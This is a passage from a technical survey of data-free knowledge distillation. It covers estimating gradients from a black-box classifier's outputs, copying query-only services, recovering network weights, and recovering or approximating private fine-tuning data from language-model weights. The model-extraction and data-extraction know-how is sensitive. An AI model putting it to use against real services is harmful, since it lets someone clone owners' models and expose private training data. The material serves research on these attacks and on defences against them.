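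The method also uses knowledge that the teacher never had. DeepSeek-V4 learned from a large amount of text what dogs look like and where people find them, and the default text encoder learned from captioned pictures. An encoder trained only on language works just as well, so the method probably doesn't depend on what the default encoder learned from pictures, but the captions still come from the language model. The best evidence that UniDFKD can work without the language model and the text encoder is that it reached 92.69% with only the centre prior and map matching, compared with 85.86% for NAYER, which does use text. That test covers one pair of networks on ten easy classes, and the descriptions may matter more with a hundred or a thousand classes.

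The method also needs white-box access to the teacher, because it multiplies the teacher's internal features by the final-layer weights and trains the generator with gradients through the whole network.

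## Teachers that can only be queried

A customer who can only send images to an online classifier and read the answers cannot use white-box methods such as UniDFKD, because they have no access to the exact gradient, the features inside the network or the stored batch normalisation statistics.

The gradient is the easiest of these to replace, because outputs are enough to estimate it. The stored statistics are beyond recovery, however many queries one makes. In a finished network, a batch normalisation layer only multiplies each value by a constant and adds another:

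$$\gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta = a x + b, \qquad a = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}, \quad b = \beta - a\mu$$

(This leaves out the small constant $\epsilon$.) Only $a$ and $b$ affect the outputs. A channel with stored mean 1, standard deviation 2, scale 2 and shift 0 computes $x - 1$, and so does a channel with stored mean 3, standard deviation 1, scale 1 and shift 2. Two teachers that differ only in this way return the same output for every query, although their summaries of the training data differ.

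Besides the input size and pixel range, the customer has to know the number of classes and whether the service returns scores or only the top label. If it returns a full list of scores, the length of the list is the number of classes. If it returns only labels, the customer has to find the number in the documentation or count the labels that appear, and a count misses any class that no query has triggered.

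### Estimating a gradient from outputs

Let $L(x)$ be a number computed from the teacher's output for image $x$, such as the log-probability of a target class, and let $g$ be its gradient. For a small step $\epsilon$ in a direction $u$,

$$L(x + \epsilon u) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\, g \cdot u$$

Querying the original image and the changed one therefore gives the slope along $u$. If $u$ changes a single pixel value, the slope is one entry of the gradient. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the full gradient takes 3,073 queries, one for the original and one for each changed copy. A 2,000-step search would take over six million queries for one image.

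A zeroth-order estimate saves queries by changing all the pixels at once in a few random directions $u_1, \dots, u_q$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x + \epsilon u_i) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\, u_i$$

Each term is approximately $(g \cdot u_i)\,u_i$. If the entries of $u_i$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of this product over all possible directions is exactly $g$.

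Network A in the earlier two-pixel example had an output of 4 and a gradient of (3, 1). A step of 0.1 along (1, 1) raises the output from 4 to 4.4, a slope of 4, and multiplying the direction by that slope gives (4, 4). A step of 0.1 along (1, −1) raises the output from 4 to 4.2, a slope of 2, which gives (2, −2). The average of the two vectors is (3, 1), the true gradient.

This worked perfectly because two perpendicular directions cover a two-pixel image. Eight directions cover very little of a space with 3,072 dimensions. For normally distributed directions in $d$ dimensions, the expected squared length of the estimate is

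$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{g}\|^2 = \|g\|^2 \left(1 + \frac{d + 1}{q}\right)$$

With $d = 3{,}072$ and $q = 8$, this is 385 times the squared length of the true gradient, so nearly all of the estimate is error. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.05. But the estimate takes nine queries instead of 3,073. Over many steps, the errors point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, while the small correct component accumulates.

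The scores also need enough decimal places. If a service rounds its probabilities to two places, a small change to the image often leaves them unchanged.

### Generators that use estimated gradients

*MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) and DFME (Truong and colleagues) use such gradient estimates to train a generator to produce images on which the teacher and student disagree. Micaelli and Storkey had done this with exact gradients. A generator has millions of weights, so estimating the gradient for them directly would take far too many queries. Both methods instead estimate the gradient with respect to the generated image, then backpropagate it through the generator, whose weights are known.

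MAZE works in cycles with batches of 128 images. In each cycle, one generator update uses ten directions and takes 128 × 11 = 1,408 queries, and five student updates take another 640. The student then trains for ten more rounds on stored images and answers, which requires no queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average. On CIFAR-10, a student reached 89.85% accuracy after 30 million queries, compared with 92.26% for its ResNet-20 teacher.

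To see how much the poor gradient estimates harmed the students, Kariyappa and colleagues repeated the attack with exact gradients. With 1.25 to 20 million queries, depending on the dataset, the students improved by only 3.8% on average. At 30 million queries, the difference was negligible. For this kind of generator, hiding the gradient mainly increases the number of queries that distillation needs.

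DFME estimates the gradient using a single random direction. The estimate is either that direction or its opposite, whichever increases the disagreement. When Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half the time, accuracy on CIFAR-10 never rose above 20%, so training depends on even this small amount of information about the gradient. Using one direction leaves 71% of the queries for training the student, compared with 31% for ten. The student reached 85% accuracy after about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. Kariyappa and colleagues, however, got worse results on CIFAR-10 when they cut the number of directions to one.

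DFME measures disagreement by the absolute difference between logits. When a service returns only probabilities, DFME has to recover the logits from the log-probabilities, which differ from them by a constant. Truong and colleagues found that the logits of trained classifiers average almost exactly zero, so they subtract the mean of the log-probabilities from each one. For example, logits of 5, 0 and −5 give log-probabilities of about −0.007, −5.007 and −10.007, and subtracting their mean, −5.007, restores the original logits. With this correction, the student of a teacher with 95.5% accuracy reached 88.1% after 20 million queries. The student reached 73.2% without the correction, and 76.7% with the KL divergence as the measure of disagreement.

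The two papers report different results for MAZE. Truong and colleagues reached only 45.6% accuracy with it on CIFAR-10, working from the published description because MAZE's developers declined to share their code. DFME's query budget excludes the queries used to choose settings, and its developers warn that the results can be sensitive to those settings.

A few real images greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Kariyappa and colleagues gave their generator 100 training images and a discriminator, so that it also learned to imitate those images. The queries needed to reach 90% of the teacher's accuracy fell from 30 million to 10 million on CIFAR-10, and from 30 million to 1.25 million on a traffic-sign dataset. In *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue that anyone compressing a large model often has some real images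 anyway, because they need them to test the result.

### ZOPGA-KD: searching over pixels with queries

ZOPGA-KD, from Mukherjee and colleagues, applies zeroth-order estimates to the pixels themselves, with no generator. For each synthetic image, it works as follows.

1. Choose a target class and start from a smooth colour gradient running in a random direction.
2. Query the teacher and take the log-probability of the target class.
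3. Draw eight small noise patterns, enlarge them to the size of the image, and query the teacher with each one added faintly.
4. Estimate the gradient from these nine answers and blend it into a running average of earlier estimates.
5. Move the image a set distance in the direction of the average, and clip its pixels to between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the target class has a probability of 0.999 or the search has taken 2,000 steps.

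If the probability is still below 0.3 after 300 steps, the search abandons the image and starts another. The estimates are far too long, but this does not matter because the step size does not depend on their length.

Much of the saving in queries comes from the small noise patterns, which begin at 4 × 4 pixels in three colours (48 values) and switch to 8 × 8 once the target class reaches a probability of 0.5. With eight directions and 48 dimensions, the cosine between the estimate and the smooth part of the gradient is roughly 0.4, compared with 0.05 for an unrestricted search over pixels. The small patterns can't add fine detail, but they avoid the speckle that an unrestricted search tends to produce.

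The student then learns to match the teacher's logits on heavily augmented copies of the images. Each augmented copy requires a new query, so 200 epochs on 40,000 images take another 8 million queries. The table gives the number of queries used to make the images and the students' accuracy.

| Teacher and dataset | Images | Generation queries | Queries per image | Student | Same student distilled on real data |
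|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 24,000 | 342 million | 14,300 | 97.40% | 99.00% |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | 48,000 | 755 million | 15,700 | 80.06% | 88.47% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 40,000 | 192 million | 4,800 | 78.41% | 82.85% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 40,000 | 36 million | 900 | 87.97% | 94.28% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 200,000 | 161 million | 800 | 91.32% | 94.57% |

The ResNet-34 that supplied the 40,000 images was 95.31% accurate. At nine queries per step, 900 queries amount to about 100 steps per image. LeNet-5, a small early network for recognising digits, needed about 16 times as many queries per image on the easiest dataset. Its average is close to the limit of 18,000 queries for a full search, so many of its images probably reached the limit or followed abandoned attempts. Even on the same dataset, AlexNet needed five times as many queries per image as ResNet-34. Mukherjee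 and colleagues do not explain the difference. Someone who doesn't know the architecture can't predict how many queries they will need.

Stopping the search at a probability of 0.6 cut the number of queries used to generate images from the ResNet to 15.7 million, but the student's accuracy fell to 82.45%. Using more images raised the accuracy of the ResNet's student by over three percentage points. For AlexNet, going from 40,000 to 200,000 images raised the number of queries to 921 million and the student's accuracy only to 79.81%.

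The 91.32% is almost the same as the 91.43% that Yin and colleagues got from DeepInversion with full access to a similar teacher. It is less impressive beside the 94.02% that Frank and Davis got on CIFAR-10 from shader patterns without any search, though they used a larger teacher and longer training. Their experiment also used only the teacher's outputs, and it took about 20 million queries if the teacher was queried on every augmented copy. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report results for a student trained on their starting images, which would show how much the search adds. They also report each student's accuracy at its best epoch on the real test set, and they tested nothing harder than CIFAR-10.

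### When the teacher returns only labels

A teacher that returns only its top label gives no information about its gradients, except at images on the boundary between two classes. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (Wang, 2021) bases its method, ZSDB3KD, on this exception.

The method takes two noise images that the teacher puts in different classes and uses binary search along the line between them to find a point on the class boundary. It makes random changes to that point, multiplies each change by +1 or −1 depending on which side of the boundary the changed image falls, and averages the results to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It uses this estimate to find the boundary point nearest the first noise image, then pushes the image away from that point. Wang reasons that training a classifier moves its boundaries away from the training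 images, so an image far from every boundary should resemble the training images more than noise does.

The distances to the boundaries then replace the missing probabilities. If an image of class $m$ lies at distance $r_n$ from the region of each other class $n$, and $S = \sum_{n \neq m} 1/r_n$, its substitute logits are

$$a_m = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad a_n = \frac{1/r_n}{S^2}$$

For example, an image of a car might be at distance 2 from the trucks and 4 from the carrots. $S$ is then 0.75, and the logits for car, truck and carrot are 1.33, 0.89 and 0.44. At Wang's temperature of 0.3, the probabilities are 0.78, 0.18 and 0.04. If both distances double, the car's probability rises to 0.95.

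When the images are real, these substitutes work about as well as the teacher's true probabilities. On CIFAR-10's own images, a half-size AlexNet student reached 78.30% accuracy with the substitutes and 77.81% with the true probabilities. On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, the figures were 77.31% and 77.18%. (Mukherjee and colleagues list the 77.31% as a CIFAR-10 result and wrongly claim to beat it by 10.66 points.) With hundreds or thousands of queries per image, a customer can therefore recover most of the benefit of training on the teacher's probabilities.

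Without real images, the AlexNet student reached 59.46%, from a teacher at 79.30%. The synthetic images must account for most of that loss, since the labelling method is the same. The method also needs many queries. Wang made 80,000 images, using 100 rounds of up to 5,000 queries each to move an image and nine more searches of the same size to label it. That is up to 545,000 queries per image, or about 44 billion in all. Mukherjee and colleagues give the same formula but put the total at 4.4 billion, which is ten times too low.

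IDEAL, a method by Zhang and colleagues, avoids estimating the teacher's gradients. It trains a generator through the student, whose gradients can be computed directly, and queries the teacher once per image. Each round creates a new generator and updates it five times, so that the student confidently assigns its images to the chosen classes and the classes stay balanced. The teacher then labels 250 images, and the student trains on them.

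An untrained student is bad at judging what a cat looks like, but the teacher's answers partly correct its mistakes. If the student takes a pattern for a cat and the teacher labels it "ship", the student learns from that label and guides the next generator slightly better. Too many generator updates would fit the images to the student's errors. Restarting the generator each round also helps, since keeping it from round to round lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.82% to 55.32%.

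IDEAL's 68.82% result took 250,000 queries to a ResNet-34 teacher with 93.85% accuracy. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per thousand queries, IDEAL would cost $250 and the smaller ZOPGA-KD run on ResNet-34 would cost about $44,000. When the teacher was a digit classifier hosted by Microsoft Azure, the student exceeded 98% accuracy after 10,000 queries.

Zhang and colleagues report that DFME reached 57.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10 million queries. Truong and colleagues reached 85% with DFME using about as many queries, so DFME probably received only labels from the teacher in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. IDEAL's advantage may not hold for a service that returns probabilities.

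### DIP-KD: structured noise instead of a search

*Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, April 2026) introduces DIP-KD, a label-only method that relies much less on optimisation. DIP-KD first makes images without using any network. It mixes noise in random proportions at several scales, from a single colour for the whole image down to individual pixels. It then rotates, warps and crops the results, and joins pairs of them along irregular curved edges, so that each image contains blobs a little like objects.

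The teacher labels these images, and a first student, the "primer", learns from the labels. Because the primer's weights are available, gradients through it can adjust the images to make them easier to tell apart, much as in CMI. The final student learns from both the teacher's labels and the primer's logits, which provide the soft outputs that the teacher does not return, though their quality is limited by the primer's.

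Nearly all the benefit comes from the initial images. On CIFAR-10, a student trained on plain noise scored 13.99%. The structured images raised this to 78.17%, and the noise at several scales accounted for 59 of the 64 points gained. Adjusting the images added 3.14 points, and the primer's soft outputs added 2.10. Vo and colleagues also ran earlier label-only methods with the same number of images, including DFHL-RS, which trains its generator through the student, as IDEAL does.

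| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 13.99% | 2.68% | 0.75% | 33.21% |
| ZSDB3KD | 56.74% | 9.19% | 3.29% | 33.43% |
| IDEAL | 67.58% | 33.64% | 23.76% | 36.90% |
| DFHL-RS | 76.50% | 51.97% | 30.52% | 40.53% |
| DIP-KD | 83.41% | 52.85% | 28.03% | 61.84% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 95.21% | 78.36% | 66.08% | 91.29% |

DIP-KD leads by 21 points on Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes at high resolution. It is slightly behind on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, where random patterns are less likely to resemble every class. MNIST is hardly a test, because plain noise gave 96.54%, the same figure Wang reported for ZSDB3KD.

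The 83.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 took 50,000 images. Vo and colleagues count images rather than queries, but labelling each image before and after the adjustment would take about 100,000 queries. ZOPGA-KD's 87.97% took 44 million queries and needed the teacher's scores. Structured noise is the obvious method to try first for anyone who pays by the query.

### Recovering the network first

Another approach is to work out the hidden network from its answers and then invert it as a white-box teacher. The first obstacle is finding the architecture. DIP-KD's results suggest that training students of several designs and seeing which copies the teacher best wouldn't identify it. When the teacher was an AlexNet trained on photographs of house numbers, an AlexNet student scored 95.94% and a ResNet-18 student 95.91%. The comparison can still show that a student is too small. With a ResNet-18 teacher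 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student scored 83.41%, an AlexNet 61.30% and a LeNet-5 32.01%. Comparing students therefore gives some indication of how large a network the task needs, but much less of how the teacher's layers connect.

Recovering weights has worked only for very small networks whose general layout was known. Kariyappa and colleagues describe an early attack that solved equations for the weights of single-layer networks with 20 neurons. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) extended a method previously limited to 256 neurons and reached 512 in one hidden layer.

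Beiser and colleagues train several students, each with four times as many hidden neurons as the teacher, to match its logits almost perfectly. In theory, every neuron in a perfect student either copies one of the teacher's neurons or computes something irrelevant to the output. A clustering step removes the irrelevant neurons and merges the duplicates, and a final round of training refines the weights. The number of clusters then gives the number of hidden neurons in the teacher, although the researchers already knew that number when they chose the size of the students.

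Whether this worked depended on the queries. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the students matched the teacher's answers well but had the wrong weights, because 60,000 images were too few to determine 407,000 parameters. Rotating and flipping the images helped little. Adding noise centred on zero also failed, because its effects on different pixels tend to cancel, so a hidden neuron's input barely changes. Beiser and colleagues instead made one copy of each image with only positive noise and another with only negative noise. This shifts the pixels in the same direction and pushes more neurons past the bend in their activation function. With 180,000 queries, the average cosine distance between true and recovered weights fell from 0.72 to 0.00000003.

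Recovering a classifier behind a commercial service would be much harder. A ResNet-34 has about 21 million parameters in dozens of layers. The small teachers also used an unusual activation function, chosen for numerical accuracy, and were queried with their own training images, which are unavailable in data-free distillation. A full recovery would provide exact gradients but not the batch normalisation statistics, which cannot be inferred from the outputs.

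### How much protection secrecy gives

Hiding the teacher's architecture and weights makes training-like inputs harder to recover and removes the strongest guide to them, but it does not prevent distillation. DFME's student reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between its generator's images and the training photographs. Related photographs work even better when they are available. Using CIFAR-100 photographs and only the teacher's outputs, the same researchers trained a student to 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, within two points of its teacher.

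A defence can stop label-only inversion without stopping data-free distillation. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a face classifier add random noise to several copies of each query and return a label based on all of them. Small changes to an image then rarely change the label, which removes the signal that a label-only inversion attack follows. The success rate of one such attack fell from 73% to 4%. The defence did not stop data-free distillation, which needs labels for a wide range of images and does not rely on small changes to any one image.

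## Language models and other networks that read text

Every search described so far, whether its gradient is exact or estimated, makes small changes to an image and keeps the ones that help. Text can't be changed gradually like this, because a language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A search can replace "cat" with "dog", but it can't move from one to the other in small steps.

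### Why a gradient step does not land on a word

The first layer of a text network is a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for each token. The later layers work with these vectors, so backpropagation gives a gradient with respect to each embedding. It gives no gradient with respect to the token itself, because looking up a row in a table has no derivative. The search can change the vector, but the new vector is almost never in the table.

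Gradient search over embeddings can find an input that the network scores highly but that corresponds to no text. Suppose a vocabulary has three words with embeddings of two numbers: "cat" (0, 0), "dog" (2, 0) and "car" (0, 2). The rest of the network multiplies the two numbers to get a score. The search starts at a random vector, (1, 0.5), where the score is 0.5 and its gradient is (0.5, 1). A step of 0.4 times the gradient leads to (1.2, 0.9) and raises the score to 1.08. The nearest word is "dog", but all three words score 0.

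Stored images are discrete too, usually with 256 levels per colour, but rounding a pixel to the nearest level changes it by at most 0.2% of the range. Zeroth-order estimates don't solve the problem, because they also rely on tiny changes to the input.

In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Data-Free Distillation for Text Classification*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained a student on synthetic embeddings instead of words. Their teacher was BERT, a transformer they had fine-tuned to classify text, and they optimised sequences of up to 128 embeddings against it. The student had to share the teacher's embedding table, since the synthetic embeddings enter the network after the table and cannot train it. BERT uses layer normalisation, so it had no stored statistics to match. The results table shows how accuracy grew on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, with a student that had a third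 as many layers as the teacher.

| Student's training inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random vectors | 25.1% |
| Vectors optimised with the class loss | 44.2% |
| The same, with BERT's usual start and end markers | 80.3% |
| The same, with varying lengths | 82.2% |
| The same, with a better spread of starting noise | 87.4% |
| The same, with a term that favours inputs the student finds hard | 88.2% |
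| Random words | 78.5% |
| Real articles | 93.8% |

The two markers alone add 36 points, so much of the gain comes from making the input look like what BERT normally receives. The full search beats random words by less than ten points. The student also started with layers copied from the teacher, which makes poor inputs more useful. The optimised vectors can't be read as text.

*Data-Free Distillation of Language Model by Text-to-Text Transfer* (2023) describes two other approaches. One trains a generator that outputs a weighted mixture of words at each position, so that gradients can pass through it. The other has a pretrained language model write sentences on chosen topics.

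### Text that the teacher writes itself

If the teacher is itself a language model that generates text, distillation hardly needs inversion. Such a model gives a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Training raises the probability that a language model assigns to its training texts, so sampling from the model one token at a time produces text that resembles them. An image classifier gives only the probability of a class for a given image, so the image methods need a search or a separate generator.

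In *LLM-QAT*, Liu, Oğuz and colleagues (2023) quantised LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, using text that the model had generated. They picked a random first token, let the model continue for up to 1,024 tokens, and repeated this to collect 100,000 samples. They then trained a copy with 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations to match the original's probabilities for each next token. The table gives average scores on eight common-sense reasoning tests.

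| Text used for fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 58.5 |
| C4, a large collection of web pages | 61.5 |
| Self-generated, always taking the likeliest token | 60.6 |
| Self-generated, sampled throughout | 62.9 |
| Self-generated, sampled after the first three to five tokens | 63.1 |
| Original model at full precision | 66.2 |

Always choosing the most likely token makes the generated text repeat itself, much like mode collapse in images. The best self-generated text beats C4 by 1.6 points, but nearly all of that gain comes from one test of yes-or-no questions, and the two are practically level on the other seven tests. This is still a good result for text that needs no outside data.

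The method is still used on recent models. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, reduced a reasoning model to 4 bits, which lowered its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 73.0% to 69.4%. Distilling on its original fine-tuning data raised the score to 71.7%. Distilling on text that the model generated from a single start token gave 70.1%, and using its answers to prompts from its reinforcement learning gave 71.9%. The start token alone probably yields too little mathematics. Distilling on random tokens gave 68.6%, slightly worse than no further training.

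In both experiments, the student began as a copy of the teacher. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder case, in which the student lacked the teacher's fine-tuning. The researchers gave OLMo 2, an open language model, only the markers that come before a user's message. Developers usually introduce such markers during fine-tuning, so the model responds with questions and answers like those in its fine-tuning data. The researchers filtered these samples with another model and trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of them. It scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems, compared with 73.8% for the same model trained on the real fine-tuning data. On a test of following instructions, it scored 50.3%, compared with 66.2%, perhaps because few of the samples involved that skill.

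### SELECT: documents that explain a change in the weights

Self-generated text doesn't help when the fine-tuned model only classifies, and it doesn't show which existing documents would serve as training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called SELECT, which needs the weights of the fine-tuned model and its base model. Many developers publish both sets of weights but keep the fine-tuning data private.

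Let $\theta_0$ be the base weights and $\theta_f$ the fine-tuned ones. With plain gradient descent and step size $\eta$, the difference between them is a sum of gradients over the training batches $B_t$:

$$\theta_f - \theta_0 = -\eta \sum_t \nabla \ell(B_t; \theta_t)$$

As with images, nobody can separate the terms after thousands of steps, and for text no gradient leads back to the words anyway. SELECT therefore looks through a public corpus $\mathcal{D}$ for a set of documents $\mathcal{B}$ that would push the base model in the same direction. If $d$ is the weight difference and $u(x) = -\nabla \ell(x; \theta_0)$ is the push from a training step on document $x$, the objective is

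$$\max_{\mathcal{B} \subseteq \mathcal{D}} \; d \cdot \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}} u(x)$$

(Morris and colleagues omit the minus sign, but a training step moves against the gradient.)

A document's gradient at the start of training may point elsewhere later on, and the intermediate checkpoints are rarely public. SELECT replaces them with $P$ points on the straight line between the two models:

$$\hat{\theta}_j = \frac{j}{P}\,\theta_0 + \Big(1 - \frac{j}{P}\Big)\theta_f$$

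It then compares the gradient at each $\hat{\theta}_j$ with the remaining difference $\theta_f - \hat{\theta}_j$ and sums the agreement over all $j$. The whole method works as follows.

1. If the fine-tuned model is a classifier, use it to label every document in the corpus. Otherwise each document's own next tokens serve as the targets.
2. Compute the gradient of each document's loss at each interpolated checkpoint, for the last layer only.
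3. Compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers.
4. Choose documents one at a time, so that the total gradient of the chosen set matches the weight difference as well as possible.
5. Fine-tune the base model on the chosen documents.

The third step makes the search affordable. The output layer of GPT-2 medium, one of the models in the tests, has about 51 million weights, so storing its gradients for 10,000 documents at one checkpoint would take about two terabytes. SELECT multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $R$ with $k = 4{,}096$ rows. If the entries of $R$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance $1/k$, then

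$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Ra) \cdot (Rb)\big] = a \cdot b$$

for any two vectors $a$ and $b$. For perpendicular vectors of length 1, the typical error is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or about 0.016. The compressed gradients take about 160 megabytes, and the selection hardly changes.

The fourth step prevents SELECT from choosing many documents with the same content. Suppose the weight difference points along (1, 1) and three documents would push the weights as shown.

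| Document | Push on the weights | Dot product with (1, 1) | Cosine with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First football report | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.89 |
| Second football report | (3, 0.9) | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| Election report | (0.5, 2) | 2.5 | 0.86 |

Ranking the documents separately selects the two football reports, whose total has a cosine of 0.89. The greedy method also selects the first football report, but then adds the election report, which brings the total to (3.5, 3) and the cosine to 0.997.

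The printed objective doesn't quite match this behaviour. It is a plain sum, so the best set is the documents with the highest individual scores. Greedy selection can do better only if it compares directions, as in the example. Morris and colleagues describe the aim as a total gradient that points the same way as the weight difference, so their program presumably measures direction.

### What SELECT recovers

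In the main test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on 10,000 examples from each of several datasets. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which were in the fine-tuning data.

| Training data | AG News (4 classes) | DBPedia (14 classes) | IMDb (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 65.62% | 40.15% | 55.21% |
| Passages with the highest individual scores | 47.97% | 20.48% | 53.19% |
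| SELECT | 80.05% | 59.91% | 63.79% |
| True fine-tuning data | 88.32% | 88.01% | 80.87% |

On AG News, SELECT closes almost two thirds of the accuracy gap between random passages and the true data. It closes about two fifths on DBPedia and a third on IMDb, whose film reviews have little in common with an encyclopedia. Choosing the passages with the highest individual scores works worse than choosing at random, because those passages tend to be near-duplicates. All the accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers trained for 100 epochs and used a validation set to pick the best model. Someone without the data would not have that set.

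For language modelling, the measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. With Llama-3.2-3B, random documents gave 3.31, SELECT 2.30 and the true data 2.01. A much simpler rule, taking the documents with the lowest perplexity, gave 2.76. With the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, that rule reached 2.63 and SELECT 2.61, so the gradients added almost nothing. (One corpus in these tests was web pages and the other Wikipedia passages, but the paper contradicts itself about which of them was the fine-tuning data.)

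SELECT finds text that has a similar effect on the model rather than reconstructing the original text, so it can return an original document only if the corpus already contains it. Morris and colleagues used sentence embeddings to measure how far the chosen passages were from the true AG News data. The distance was 1.11 for random passages, 1.07 for SELECT's and 0.685 for a set drawn entirely from the true data, so SELECT closed only about a tenth of the gap between the random set and the true set. In the Llama tests the distance barely changed, although the chosen documents trained much better models.

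The choice of corpus therefore matters a lot. For the AG News classifier, SELECT reached 79.2% with Wikipedia passages and 81.8% with AG News articles, but only 36.3% with film reviews.

Morris and colleagues also assume that the searcher knows the optimiser, but this mattered less. With plain gradient descent, the weight difference is a sum of gradients, and SELECT's documents gave perplexities between 1.97 and 2.12. Adam rescales each gradient, which raised the range to 2.15–2.38. AdamW, which also shrinks the weights during training, raised it to 2.44–2.73. Random documents never gave a perplexity below 3.39.

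Comparing the original and fine-tuned models more directly can show what fine-tuning taught a model, without training a replacement. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) generates text while amplifying the difference between the two models' logits at each token. This recovers specific facts from the fine-tuning data and needs only the models' outputs. In one case it also revealed a fictional person whom nobody had meant to include. The language model that wrote the fine-tuning data had kept repeating the character, another instance of mode collapse. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe in words how it has changed.

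### WARP: the proportions of the training data

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, July 2026) estimates what share of the fine-tuning data came from each of several known sources, called domains, rather than recovering a set of documents. Like SELECT, it requires the base model and uses interpolated checkpoints. It also requires labelled samples from every domain, though these need not be the ones the developer used.

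For each sample $x_i$ and interpolated checkpoint $\tilde{\theta}_t$, WARP computes how strongly a training step on that sample would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model:

$$m_{i,t} = \frac{-\nabla \ell(x_i; \tilde{\theta}_t) \cdot v_t}{\|v_t\|}, \qquad v_t = \theta_f - \tilde{\theta}_t$$

It rescales the scores at each checkpoint to run from 0 to 1, then averages them within each domain. With four domains and 15 checkpoints, this gives a table of 60 numbers. The simpler way to turn the table into proportions is to average over the checkpoints and apply a softmax with temperature $\tau$. If two domains average 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.2 gives shares of 73% and 27%, while 0.1 gives 88% and 12%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the temperature, which cannot be read from the weights. The other way is to fine-tune many copies of the base model on known mixtures and train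 a small network to predict the mixture from the table.

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and a small GPT-2, using the classes of four text datasets as domains. For each dataset, they fine-tuned each model on 40 mixtures of 5,000 examples. They measured error as the average difference between the estimated and true share of a domain.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every domain | 0.154 | 0.154 |
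| Membership inference on each sample | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with softmax | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| WARP with a trained network and real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

The trained network reduces the error of the membership-inference method by about a quarter. The softmax version is worse than membership inference on BERT, although Huang and colleagues write that it beats every baseline. The interpolated checkpoints work better than the real ones saved during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training follows a noisy path and that the straight line of interpolated checkpoints gives cleaner scores.

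WARP does not need to know the optimiser, but its better version requires fine-tuning many extra models. In each round of testing, its network learned from 32 models that the researchers had fine-tuned on known mixtures of the same data. Topics within one labelled dataset are also much easier to tell apart than the dozens of overlapping sources used to train a large language model, which usually goes through several kinds of training. Huang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

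### Testing a text by training the model to reproduce it

A third question is whether a model was trained on a particular text. Ordinary membership inference leaves the model unchanged and measures, for instance, its loss on the text. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (February 2026), Yin, Morris and colleagues instead continue training the model. Their method needs the model's weights and the candidate text, but not the base model or the original optimiser.

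1. Split each candidate text into an opening and an ending.
2. Have the model write several continuations of the opening.
3. Reward each continuation for its similarity to the true ending, for example by the share of the ending's words that it contains.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded continuations more likely, and repeat from step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, write new continuations and score the candidate by how closely they match its ending.

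The method relies on the idea that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do and adds little new information. A text from the training data should then be easier to bring back than an unfamiliar one. The danger is that the reward itself teaches the model the ending. To limit this, the researchers compare each continuation $\hat{y}$ with the true ending $g_0$ and with endings $g_1, \dots, g_K$ from other candidates, and reward the best match:

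$$r = \max_{0 \le j \le K} \text{sim}(\hat{y}, g_j)$$

A refined version uses an ordinary loss-based estimate $p$ of the probability that the text was in the training data. It gives weight $p$ to the reward above and weight $1 - p$ to the highest similarity to any of the other endings. If a continuation has a similarity of 0.5 to the true ending and its highest similarity to the others is 0.3, its reward is 0.46 when $p$ is 0.8 and 0.34 when $p$ is 0.2.

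The next table gives the refined version's results for models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each score is the percentage chance that a random training text ranks above a random unseen one, so guessing would score 50.

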